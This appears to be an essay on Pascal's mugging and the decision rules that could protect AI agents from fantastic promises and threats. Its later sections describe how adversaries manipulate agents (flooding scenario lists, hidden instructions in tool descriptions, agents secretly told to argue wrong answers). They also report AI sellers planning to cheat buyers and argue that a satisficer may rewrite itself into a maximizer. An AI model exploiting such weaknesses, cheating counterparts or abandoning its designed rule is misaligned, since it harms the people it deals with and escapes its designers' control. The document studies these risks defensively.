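Every rule for refusing long shots has a drawback. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years with probability 0.999^2. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

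Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, turns this kind of story into an argument for what he calls fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure benefit. The argument has two premises:

1. Minimal trade-offs: there is some fraction r below 1, such as 0.999, for which a large enough increase in a prize always makes up for multiplying its probability by r.
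2. Transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms: a chain of improvements ends with something better than it started with.

The argument starts with saving one life for certain. The first premise implies that saving some larger number of lives with probability 0.999 is better, that saving a still larger number with probability 0.999^2 is better still, and so on. After about 20,700 steps, the probability has fallen below one in a billion. The second premise implies that this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. More steps would reach any other probability above zero, and the same argument works for any sure benefit, so fanaticism follows.

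The argument does not assume that the agent maximizes expected value, so switching to another decision rule does not necessarily avoid the conclusion. Someone who rejects the conclusion must either give up transitivity, which exposes them to money pumps, or refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if following it means refusing a trade of this kind however large the gain, and "reckless" if following it means taking the long shot. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to reject the first premise than to accept fanaticism.

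#### The price of timidity

Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value. Beckstead and Thomas object that the agent's choices then depend on things it cannot affect. If wonderful events in distant galaxies have already brought the world close to the limit, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth would add only trivial value. Wilkinson adapts an older form of this objection, in which a person must study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today.

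A ceiling can also make ordinary gambles go wrong. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring a person very close to it, and consider two coin flips:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

This case involves no tiny probabilities. The extra 10^80 years add almost nothing under the ceiling, so one second of misery can be enough to favour the first option.

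Wilkinson also argues that doubling all the values in two gambles should not, it seems, change which is better. A rule that rejects fanaticism must either violate this principle or be absurdly sensitive to probability. In the second case, there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three principles: that preferences do not run in circles, a weak dominance principle, and that any outcome could be made better or worse.

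#### The price of recklessness

Reckless theories have trouble with the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite, although the player always wins a finite amount. An agent that values the prizes this way would rather play again than keep any result it could get. If it holds tickets for two separate games, the tickets are equally good at the start, but after the first game it will want to trade the result for the second ticket, whatever that result is. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a problem like this affects every reckless theory, including those that do not use expected utility.

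Infinite rewards also easily dominate the decisions of reckless agents. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a century for certain, then so is the same chance of an infinite life. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a number system in which different infinite gambles have different values, so that a half chance of playing the St. Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it. This helps an agent compare infinite gambles, but a tiny chance of eternity in heaven still has infinite expected value, so the agent is just as fanatical.

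Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad of these positions, partly because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. This weakens the intuition against paying the mugger, but it does not make paying him safe. An AI designer has an additional reason to reject fanaticism, because any stranger could exploit a fanatical agent by promising it a large enough payoff.

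### Repairing the maximizer

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) notes two general ways to reject fanaticism: limit how much value an outcome can have, or treat small probabilities differently. One can also keep the theory as it is and argue that the mugger's claim deserves a much lower probability, or that other possibilities cancel it out.

#### Bounded utility

De Blanc suggests that the simplest repair is to bound the utility function. If no outcome can have a utility above 100, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance adds at most a ten-trillionth of a unit of expected utility, whatever a stranger promises. The function also needs a floor, because a stranger can threaten an enormous loss.

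The main objection to a bound is the drawback of timidity already described. Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on protecting AI agents from such offers, adds that a bound can look like an arbitrary change to the agent's goals. For example, an AI built to make paperclips might value every additional paperclip equally. This second objection is weaker for a designer than for a philosopher, because a designer can choose a goal whose value levels off.

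Bounding an agent's utility function can also lead it to favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, utility is already near its upper bound, so further improvements add little. The agent may therefore prefer an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, rather than one that helps everyone if it is false.

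#### Ignoring small probabilities

Another idea, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to treat any probability below a cutoff as zero. But whether a risk falls below the cutoff can depend on how the agent describes it. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, gives the example of a risk to human survival of 1 in 100 per century, or 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a cutoff of one in a billion, an agent that plans by the century would act on the risk, and one that plans by the minute would ignore it.

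Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a small share of the probability at each end, considering those outcomes only to break ties. This avoids the problem of finely divided outcomes. But then a chance just under the cutoff of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just over it of creating one.

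Razdan tries to make the cutoff less arbitrary by tying it to the probability that the agent's reasoning or senses have failed badly, perhaps 10^−10 for a well-designed system. He argues that evidence can never make a hypothesis less probable than that believable, because a malfunction will always explain the evidence better. Lotteries are a counterexample. A particular twelve-digit number might have a prior chance of winning of only 10^−12, but an agent that sees it announced should usually believe the announcement, because a malfunction would be very unlikely to produce exactly that number.

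He accepts that people may worry about a cutoff that ignores grave but unlikely dangers, such as a nuclear meltdown. He replies that most such dangers are far more probable than 10^−10, and that separate safety analyses can handle the rest. This seems reasonable for a narrow system inside a well-run power plant, but an agent that acts on its own in many settings may have no separate safety team.

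#### Penalizing claims of vast influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the mugger's claim is improbable because, if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, hardly any of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. A person should therefore think it extremely unlikely that they are one of those few. In a simple version from the EA Forum, the chance that someone can affect 10^n people is about 1 in 10^n. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

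This explains why the claim is suspicious instead of merely ruling it out. But the penalty can also dismiss hypotheses probable enough to take seriously, an objection by Yudkowsky reported in the encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging*. For instance, to overcome the penalty, a scientist who found good evidence that an action would affect 10^30 future people would need observations about 10^30 times more likely if this was true than if it was false. Few experiments are that reliable, since the chance that the equipment has failed is much greater than 10^−30.

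The penalty is also too weak to keep the expected number of people affected finite. If the chance of affecting 10^n people is 10^−n, each value of n adds 10^n × 10^−n = 1 to the expected number. Adding these contributions gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the same infinite sum as in the St. Petersburg game. A steeper penalty would make the sum finite, but the agent would then dismiss even more good evidence.

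Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that require a lot of computation. He worried that an agent using it would conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation.

#### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend ordinary expected utility theory by continuing Bostrom's dialogue. A stranger points out that someone else in the alley might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger's trick is to mention only the fantastic rewards for paying. Once Pascal also considers the equally fantastic rewards for not paying, the two cancel out, and he keeps his wallet.

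This does not require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car slightly increases the risk of harm from climate change, and no equally likely benefit cancels it. Likewise, stepping away from the mugger lowers the chance of being knocked out, so Pascal should take that chance seriously even if he divides it into trillions of tiny chances.

The mugger can reply that his promise makes it at least slightly more likely that Pascal will be rewarded for paying. Hiller and Hasan answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. Suppose such a being would ask for it one time in a million, while an ordinary person in a dark alley would ask one time in a thousand. The request then makes it about 1,000 times less likely that the mugger has magic powers. This argument is persuasive,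 and it applies to much of the fraud that an AI agent might encounter.

The main objection is that the possibilities may not cancel exactly. Yudkowsky had already warned that an AI that calculated the probabilities would base its whole decision on whatever tiny difference remained. In Bostrom's example, paying offers an expected gain of 100 days and costs 1, so Pascal should refuse only if an equal reward for refusing is more than 99% as likely as the reward for paying. If the mugger promises a million times as much and Pascal does not change the probabilities, the figure rises to 99.999999%. Hiller and Hasan say Pascal has no reason to favour either side. That is believable for a person reasoning roughly, but an AI that must assign a number to each probability will rarely assign the same number to both.

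### One message to the water agent

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a stranger messages the water agent, asking it to hand over its whole budget (plan D). The stranger claims that this will bring an immense benefit and that any other choice will cause an immense disaster. The agent gives the claim a probability of 10^−9. If the claim is true, plan D scores 10^12 and every other plan scores −10^12. If it is false, plan D scores 0 and the other plans score as before.

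| Plan | Average score if the claim is false | Score if it is true | Expected value | Scenarios with a score of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | −10^12 | −925 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 61 | −10^12 | −939 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 40 | −10^12 | −960 | 0 of 5 |
| D | 0 | 10^12 | 1,000 | 1 of 5 |

An expected value maximizer hands over the budget. So does a maximin agent, because the worst score for plan D is 0 and the worst for every other plan is −10^12. The maximin agent gives in more easily, since it would make the same choice even if the claim had a probability of 10^−100.

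A satisficer that counts the scenarios in which a plan reaches a target of 50 keeps plan B, as long as the stranger adds only one scenario to its list. If an info-gap agent starts from the most likely state, in which rainfall is ordinary and the stranger's claim is false, it rejects plan D because the plan's score of 0 there already misses the target. A maximizer whose utility stays between −100 and 100 chooses plan A. The claim changes its expected utility for each plan by about a ten-millionth of a point.

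The next table adds a version with a promise but no threat. If the promise is genuine, plan D scores 10^12 and the other plans score as they would under ordinary rainfall.

| Design | Promise and threat | Promise only |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | D | D |
| Maximin | D | C |
| Minimax regret | D | D |
| Counting scenarios, target 50 | B | B |
| Info-gap from the most likely state, target 50 | A or B | A or B |
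| Least fragile expected score, target 50 | D | B |
| Utility limited to between −100 and 100 | A | A |
| Risk-averse utility, α = 0.01 | D | A |

Robust satisficing does not always protect the agent. The agent that minimizes fragility compares its *expected* score with its target. If its reference distribution gives the threat a probability of 10^−9, plans A, B and C all miss the target even when that distribution is correct, and only plan D reaches it. The same agent resists the promise on its own, because plan D's expected score would fall sharply if one billionth of the probability moved. The risk-averse agent also resists the promise but gives in to the threat, because its utility is bounded above but not below.

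### The cost of protection

The designs that reject plan D do so without examining whether the claim is true. Suppose the warning comes from engineers who have found a fault in an upstream dam, and repairing it would use up the whole budget. As the evidence gets stronger, the probability of disaster rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred and then to one in two. The satisficer that counts scenarios keeps plan B throughout, and would keep it even at 99%.

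The info-gap agent changes its mind only when the disaster becomes its best estimate, or when it starts from a different state. The maximizer with limited utility does respond to the evidence, but slowly. If p is the probability of disaster, it repairs the dam when

100p > 75(1 − p) − 100p,

which means that p must be greater than about 27%. A 20% chance of the disaster would not be enough.

Its designers could set wider limits. With limits of plus and minus 1 million, the agent would repair the dam if the chance of disaster was greater than about 1 in 27,000, but it would still ignore the stranger's message. The limits determine how likely a disaster must be before the agent will spend its budget to prevent it. No limits are right for every case, because some real dangers are less likely to happen than some fraudulent claims are to be true.

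The engineers and the stranger differ in the quality of their evidence. An agent that judges evidence well relies less on its decision rule for protection, which favours Hiller and Hasan's approach wherever it works. But some cases fall between these two examples. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who appeals to plausible facts instead of magic. The mugger argues that everyday actions have a minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future, so even buying a stranger a pint of beer might matter enormously. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works here only if equally likely opposite effects cancel these out, and they think at least some do.

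People sometimes dismiss any concern about a large catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum, this is a mistake, because the term applies only when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. A 1% risk of disaster is an ordinary reason to buy insurance, and an agent design that cannot take such a risk into account is defective.

### Language models and the St. Petersburg game

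Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game for dollars. A strict maximizer of expected money would pay any price, while people usually offer a small sum. The researchers asked each model repeatedly at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and took its median bid. At the higher temperature, 26 models named a finite price, and the median was $10; at the lower temperature, 25 did, and the median was $20.

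The models seemed as cautious as people, so the researchers changed the game to find out why. In one version, the game stopped after 20 flips, which removed the largest prizes and lowered the expected value to $21. This can only make the game worse, so a cautious player should offer the same or less. Yet 26 models at the higher temperature and 25 at the lower one bid in line with the new expected value, so many of them must have offered more for the worse game. They seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and given a conventional answer when it was infinite.

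Other versions gave similar signs that the caution was shallow:

- When the researchers gave a model $10,000 and 100 games to play at a fixed price, about half of the models bid the maximum of $100 a game, committing all their money.
- When the researchers told the models that they had either $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 bid close to everything they had. Only five raised their bids moderately with wealth, as people tend to.
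- When the researchers assigned the models jobs with low, middle or high incomes, most showed no consistent change.

At the lower temperature, asking the models to imagine being human raised the number of humanlike response patterns in the changed games from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 patterns stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also compared three pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered more than half of the bids, but most of the underlying patterns did not change.

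A low bid in a famous puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model would refuse a mugger. The study also has limits. The bids were hypothetical, and the researchers required a bare number as the answer and switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models. The newest models dated from April 2026, and the researchers did not compare the models with people who had answered exactly the same questions. A closer test would put a fantastic promise in an agent's ordinary work, then vary the probability and the stakes separately to see which changed its decision.

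## Manipulation by other agents

The stranger who wrote to the water agent sent one message and knew nothing about the agent's decision rule. An adversary who knows the rule can work out which input would change the agent's choice, then try to influence that input. This makes manipulation harder to handle than ordinary uncertainty about something like rainfall, which does not respond to the city's plans. An adversary looks for cases in which the rule works badly and tries to bring them about.

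### What an adversary would try to change

Each design relies heavily on some inputs and ignores others. The table is inferred from how the rules work, not from an experiment.

| Design | Input an adversary would try to change | Input that makes little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value maximizer | Stakes and probabilities | How many scenarios a possibility is divided into |
| Maximizer with limited utility | Probabilities | Stakes beyond the limit |
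| Maximin | The worst outcome of each option | Probabilities |
| Satisficer that counts scenarios | The scenario list and the target | How far an outcome is above or below the target |
| Info-gap | The best estimate and the target | Claims about remote possibilities |

An adversary can most easily manipulate an expected value maximizer by raising the stakes. Suppose complying with the adversary would reduce the agent's expected value by c, and the agent assigns probability p to the adversary keeping its promise. A formula in Razdan implies that the agent complies once the promised reward is greater than c/p. The water agent would lose the 75 points it expects from plan A by handing over the budget, so at a probability of one in a billion, a promise of more than 75 billion points is enough. The adversary can promise a larger number just as easily. By attaching promises to different outcomes,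 it could reverse any of the agent's preferences, which Razdan equates with rewriting the agent's utility function.

A maximin agent chooses plan C, whose worst score is 40, over the big reservoir, whose worst score is 10. A builder who wants the reservoir contract only has to get the agent to consider one more scenario, in which the local tanks fail and C scores 9. The agent will then choose the reservoir, however unlikely it thinks that scenario is.

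The same builder could influence a satisficer by changing its target. The satisficer chose plan B when the city needed a score of 50, but it would choose the reservoir if the builder convinced it that the city needed 75. If the agent sets its target relative to the best available option, the builder could also move the target by adding an option, even one that the agent rejects.

Far-fetched stories have little effect on an info-gap agent, but its choices depend heavily on its initial estimate. In the earlier rainfall example, the agent estimated rainfall at 5 and chose decision 2, which succeeds between 1 and 9, over decision 3, which fails only between 6 and 7. Suppose someone lowers the estimate to 3 by tampering with the rain gauges. Decision 2 can now tolerate an error of only 2 and decision 3 an error of 3, so the agent switches to decision 3, although the actual rainfall has not changed.

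### Ten messages instead of one

The agent that counts scenarios refused to hand over its budget when the stranger sent one message. Suppose the stranger instead sends ten versions of the message with slightly different stories, and the agent adds each one to its list as a separate scenario. The list now has 14 scenarios. Plan D, which hands over the budget, reaches the target of 50 in ten of them, plan B in three, plan A in one and plan C in none, so the agent chooses D. Four messages would have been enough, because D would then succeed in four of eight scenarios and B in three.

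One defence is to weight each scenario by its probability. Even if the agent gives each of the ten stories a probability of one in a billion, plan D's successes have a total weight of only about one in 100 million, while plan B's have a weight of 0.9. Weighting also lets the agent respond to real warnings. In the faulty dam example, it would pay for the repair once the probability of disaster passed about 47%. But the agent would then be an expected utility maximizer with an all-or-nothing utility function. Anyone who chose satisficing because the probabilities were unavailable cannot use this defence.

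A cruder version avoids probabilities by counting all messages from one sender as a single scenario. The stranger could get around this by writing under several names. This version would also count a careful engineering report on ten ways the dam could fail as one scenario.

The agent's designers could instead limit who may add scenarios. If only the water company's staff can do so, the stranger's messages never reach the list, but neither do warnings from outside engineers unless the staff add them. The staff, rather than the agent, would then have to judge which outside warnings deserve attention.

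Fixing the target in advance protects against the builder but not against the ten messages. It also leaves the agent with an outdated target when the city's needs really change, for example because its population grows. A reasonable compromise may be to let people revise the target through a separate process that nobody can trigger by writing to the agent.

### Threats against an agent that gives in

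Adversaries can manipulate an agent without deceiving it, by making a threat that both sides understand. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine a researcher who has the source code of an AI agent that trades on the stock market and can predict exactly what it will do. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million. Once the researcher has released the virus, paying is cheaper, so an agent that considers only the consequences of its action at that moment will pay. But the researcher is cautious and releases the virus only after predicting that the agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat.

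Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should evaluate whole policies, such as "refuse if threatened", instead of evaluating each action when the time comes. An agent can do this and still maximize expected utility.

Refusing can still be costly if the blackmailer makes mistakes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a case in which an agent whose policy is to pay always receives a threat and loses $1,000. An agent that refuses receives a threat only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay, which happens 0.09% of the time. Its expected loss is $900, which implies that the threatened harm is $1 million. Refusing is therefore slightly better, but paying would be cheaper if the blackmailer made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time.

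Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way to exploit an agent without threats or lies. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on request. The researcher sends a request in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The request explains all this. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence will pay, because paying after a request means there is no scandal. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and the researcher can collect the money 99.6% of the time.

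None of these works discusses robust satisficers, but their arguments suggest that satisficing alone offers little protection. Suppose an agent's target is to lose no more than $120 million. In the virus example, only paying meets the target, so the agent pays. If the target is public, the blackmailer knows it can demand up to $120 million.

A demanding target can have the opposite effect. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers two agents dividing $100. If one of them would find anything less than $80 terrible, the other will probably let it have $80. If both feel this way, they get nothing. A satisficer with a target of $80 would be in a similar position if it really regarded $79 as no better than nothing.

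The same paper suggests that an agent could discourage blackmailers by publicly changing its utility function so that giving in would be very bad for it. But blackmail is hard to define. The agent might still want to bribe some enemies to become allies, and a rule against giving in to demands might forbid this too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that an agent able to make binding commitments can also make credible threats. A commitment may be a mistake, but it may be credible only if no human can reverse it.

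#### Redirecting threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, studied surrogate goals, a response to threats that does not require the agent to refuse. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The owner can make the business's AI agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 of its own money as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the owner is unharmed. This helps only if the rival believes the agent has the surrogate goal and switches to the new threat.

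Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios to test whether language models could respond to threats against a surrogate goal in the same way as ordinary threats. Simply instructing a model to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure, which had the fewest side effects. In that procedure, the model detects a threat against the surrogate goal, translates it into an ordinary threat and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation.

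Their preliminary tests are perhaps more worrying. Some models tended never to give in to threats, but even strong models often gave in as readily to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a real one. The researchers had to add instructions to correct this before they could test anything else. The study used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may respond differently.

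### Learning while an adversary interferes

An adversary can also interfere with an agent's actions while the agent is still learning their effects. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) presents two algorithms for this problem. In each round, the agent chooses a setting, such as the parameters of a controller. The adversary sees the choice and shifts it, up to a limit called its budget. The agent then learns which setting took effect and receives a noisy measurement of the resulting reward. It does not know the reward function or the adversary's budget, which may change from round to round. The agent aims to reach a target reward.

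As in RoBOS, the same researchers' earlier algorithm, the agent keeps a statistical model of the rewards, with a margin of error for every setting. The two new algorithms use this model differently:

- AdveRS-1 chooses the setting with the lowest fragility, measured per unit of shift.
- AdveRS-2 chooses the setting with the largest critical radius, meaning the largest shift it can withstand in every direction and still reach the target. This is info-gap robustness measured around the agent's own choice.

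Both use optimistic estimates of the reward, as RoBOS does. Saday and colleagues also describe a family of rules between the two. Each rule finds the smallest k for which the reward is always at least

target − (k × shift)^p.

With p = 1 this is the AdveRS-1 rule, and as p grows it approaches the AdveRS-2 rule. A higher p gives more protection against small shifts and less against large ones.

#### Why no method can guarantee the target

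An adversary with an unlimited budget can replace every choice the agent makes with the worst one. If two settings are worth 0 and 1, the adversary can move the agent to the setting worth 0 in every round, so the agent never observes the other.

Even an adversary with a limited budget may be able to keep the agent from ever reaching its target. Suppose the agent chooses a setting from 0 to 1, the reward equals the setting and the target is 1. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can lower every choice by 0.1, so the agent misses the target by at least 0.1 in each round, however much it learns.

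The guarantee for AdveRS-1 reflects this. With high probability, its total shortfall below the target after T rounds is at most

4β√(Tγ) + B × (the sum of the adversary's budgets).

β reflects the width of the margins of error, γ measures how much T observations can reveal about the reward function, and B limits how steep that function can be. For common types of model, the first term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average per round falls toward zero, but the second term's average does not if the adversary keeps its budget. The example with rewards from 0 to 1 proves that no algorithm can avoid such a term in general.

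AdveRS-2 has a guarantee without the second term, but only if the adversary's budget never exceeds the largest critical radius of any setting, meaning that some setting can withstand the adversary.

#### What the experiments found

Saday and colleagues compared their algorithms with StableOpt, a robust optimization algorithm that needs a radius instead of a target, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

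In an artificial problem with a target of −10, the adversary's budget was first 0.5, small enough for the target to be achievable. AdveRS-2 consistently reached the target. StableOpt kept missing it when its radius was four times the true budget or half of it. AdveRS-1 sometimes missed the target, but did better than StableOpt did with the wrong radius. When the budget rose to 1.5, every method kept missing the target, as the theory predicts, and the intermediate rule with p = 2 had the smallest shortfall.

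They also tried different targets and radii on this problem, using random shifts instead of deliberate attacks. The table shows some of the results as average shortfalls below the target.

| Method | Target −30 | Target −10 | Target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdveRS-1 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 12.81 |
| AdveRS-2 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 3.14 |
| Robust optimization, radius 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| Robust optimization, radius 1.05 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 15.68 |
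| Robust optimization, radius 2.00 | 0.20 | 6.75 | 25.72 |

AdveRS-2 had the smallest shortfall at all five targets tested, though sometimes by very little. AdveRS-1 always did worse than robust optimization with the best radius for each target. But the best radius fell from 1.52 at the lowest target to 0.10 at the highest, so a designer could not have picked one radius that worked well for all five.

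The second test again involved insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, using a patient simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The agent could choose a dose of up to 15 units. The true amount of carbohydrate in a meal differed from the patient's announcement by a random error with a standard deviation of 32, roughly the carbohydrate in two slices of bread. All of the methods kept missing the target. StableOpt did best when its radius equaled the standard deviation, but both AdveRS algorithms did better than StableOpt when the radius was three times that size or a third of it.

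In a third test, the agent chose among 4,096 settings for a controller that balances a pendulum. AdveRS-2 did better than StableOpt even when StableOpt had the correct budget. AdveRS-1 kept missing the target, but it could still beat StableOpt when StableOpt had the wrong budget.

These results support using a target when the adversary's strength is hard to estimate. The comparison somewhat favours the AdveRS algorithms because it scores methods by their shortfall below a target, which StableOpt does not try to minimize. The diabetes test involves honest mistakes rather than an opponent. More importantly for AI agents, the adversary can shift the agent's choices but cannot change its target, falsify its measurements or add possibilities to its model. An agent that reads messages from strangers might face an adversary that tries all of these.

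### Tests on language models

An adversary can learn a language model's decision rule from its behaviour, even though the model usually has no explicit rule to read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, had models choose repeatedly between two planets in search of gold. They trained a small neural network to imitate each model, then trained an adversary to steer the imitation towards one planet by deciding when each planet paid out. The adversary had to allot 25 payouts to each planet over 100 rounds, so it could not make one planet richer. They then tested the adversary against the real models.

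| Model | Chose the adversary's planet before | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The last three models were predictable because they tended to stay with whichever planet rewarded them early, like a satisficer that stops searching once it finds something acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the model received 20 units and could invest some with a trustee. The investment tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. A trustee trained to maximize its own earnings made 377 units from GPT-3.5 and 273 from human players. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the trustee ended up with less than the models did. But they were just as cautious with a trustee trained to share the gains equally, and both sides earned little.

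#### Following the majority

The closest parallel to the ten messages is an experiment in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026). A model answered questions after reading the opinions of five other AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such agents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, the accuracy of Gemma3 12B fell below 10%. A reasoning model was similarly vulnerable.

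This does not prove that the models were counting opinions. Following a majority is sensible when its members reached their conclusions independently, but here they had not. The stranger who sends all ten messages exploits the same mistake, since those messages are not independent either.

#### Agents as shoppers

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals and building work from other AI agents. The buyers accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which the paper describes as satisficing. A seller could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by making a better offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted fake credentials, scare stories about competitors and instructions hidden in descriptions, yet in some conditions it always took the first proposal.

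Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this exposure in money. They showed models two similar products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a recommendation from experts offset a price increase of 19.8%, and a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product offset 12.9%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 1.6% and 1.8%, partly because it reacted more strongly to price. Such claims may contain useful information, so accepting a higher price because of them is not always a mistake. But GPT-4o also accepted a price about 22% higher when the listing said that nine out of ten buyers keep a product instead of the equivalent statement that one in ten returns it.

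Sellers can also be AI agents, and they may find a weakness without being told to look. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that every AI seller in a simulated market with reputation scores planned to cheat near the end, and about 43% planned to exploit the early rounds, before buyers' feedback affected their scores. In another simulation, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI sellers got away with widespread fraud because AI buyers seemed to judge them mostly by price.

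#### Limiting what the agent reads

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested defences for agents that choose software tools from a public list. Adding four kinds of praise, without factual claims, to a tool's description raised the share of agents choosing it by about 43 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano chose some tools that could not do the job. When the request exceeded a tool's stated numerical limit, praise raised the rate of such mistakes from 16% to 51%. In an exploratory test of five models, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one.

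Replacing the descriptions with fixed fields, such as the maximum file size, worked better. When the weaker tool came with praise, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time from ordinary descriptions and 88% of the time from fields alone. Using fixed fields resembles limiting who may add scenarios, and it presumably has the same drawback, since a seller cannot mention a relevant fact that has no field.

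*Market Signal Injection* (2026) illustrates the extreme version of this defence. Market commentary changed the prices that language models set, but it had no effect on a simple program that used only the stated market parameters. That program would also miss any useful news in the commentary.

Instructing a model to follow a more cautious rule may not change its choices. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a prompt about worst cases raised the share of models' explanations that used worst-case language from 2% to 43%, but the average gap between their bids and what the item was worth to them barely moved, from $3.24 to $3.07. Asking models to play a risk-averse character widened the gap from $3.20 to $4.71. A designer who wants an agent to use maximin or robust satisficing has to check what it chooses, because its explanations may describe a rule it does not follow.

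## Whether a satisficing agent stays one

An agent can stop following its decision rule even if nobody interferes with it. It might rewrite its own program, build another agent that follows a different rule, or abandon a plan after learning something new. A designer who chooses satisficing for safety therefore needs to know whether the agent has any reason to remain a satisficer.

### Armstrong's argument

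Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer that can modify itself may be as dangerous as a maximizer. His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If it values every paperclip equally and its threshold is nine, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument has three steps:

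1. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, because it always takes the best action and the satisficer sometimes does not. Armstrong sets aside cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.
2. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer take over.
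3. When the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way.

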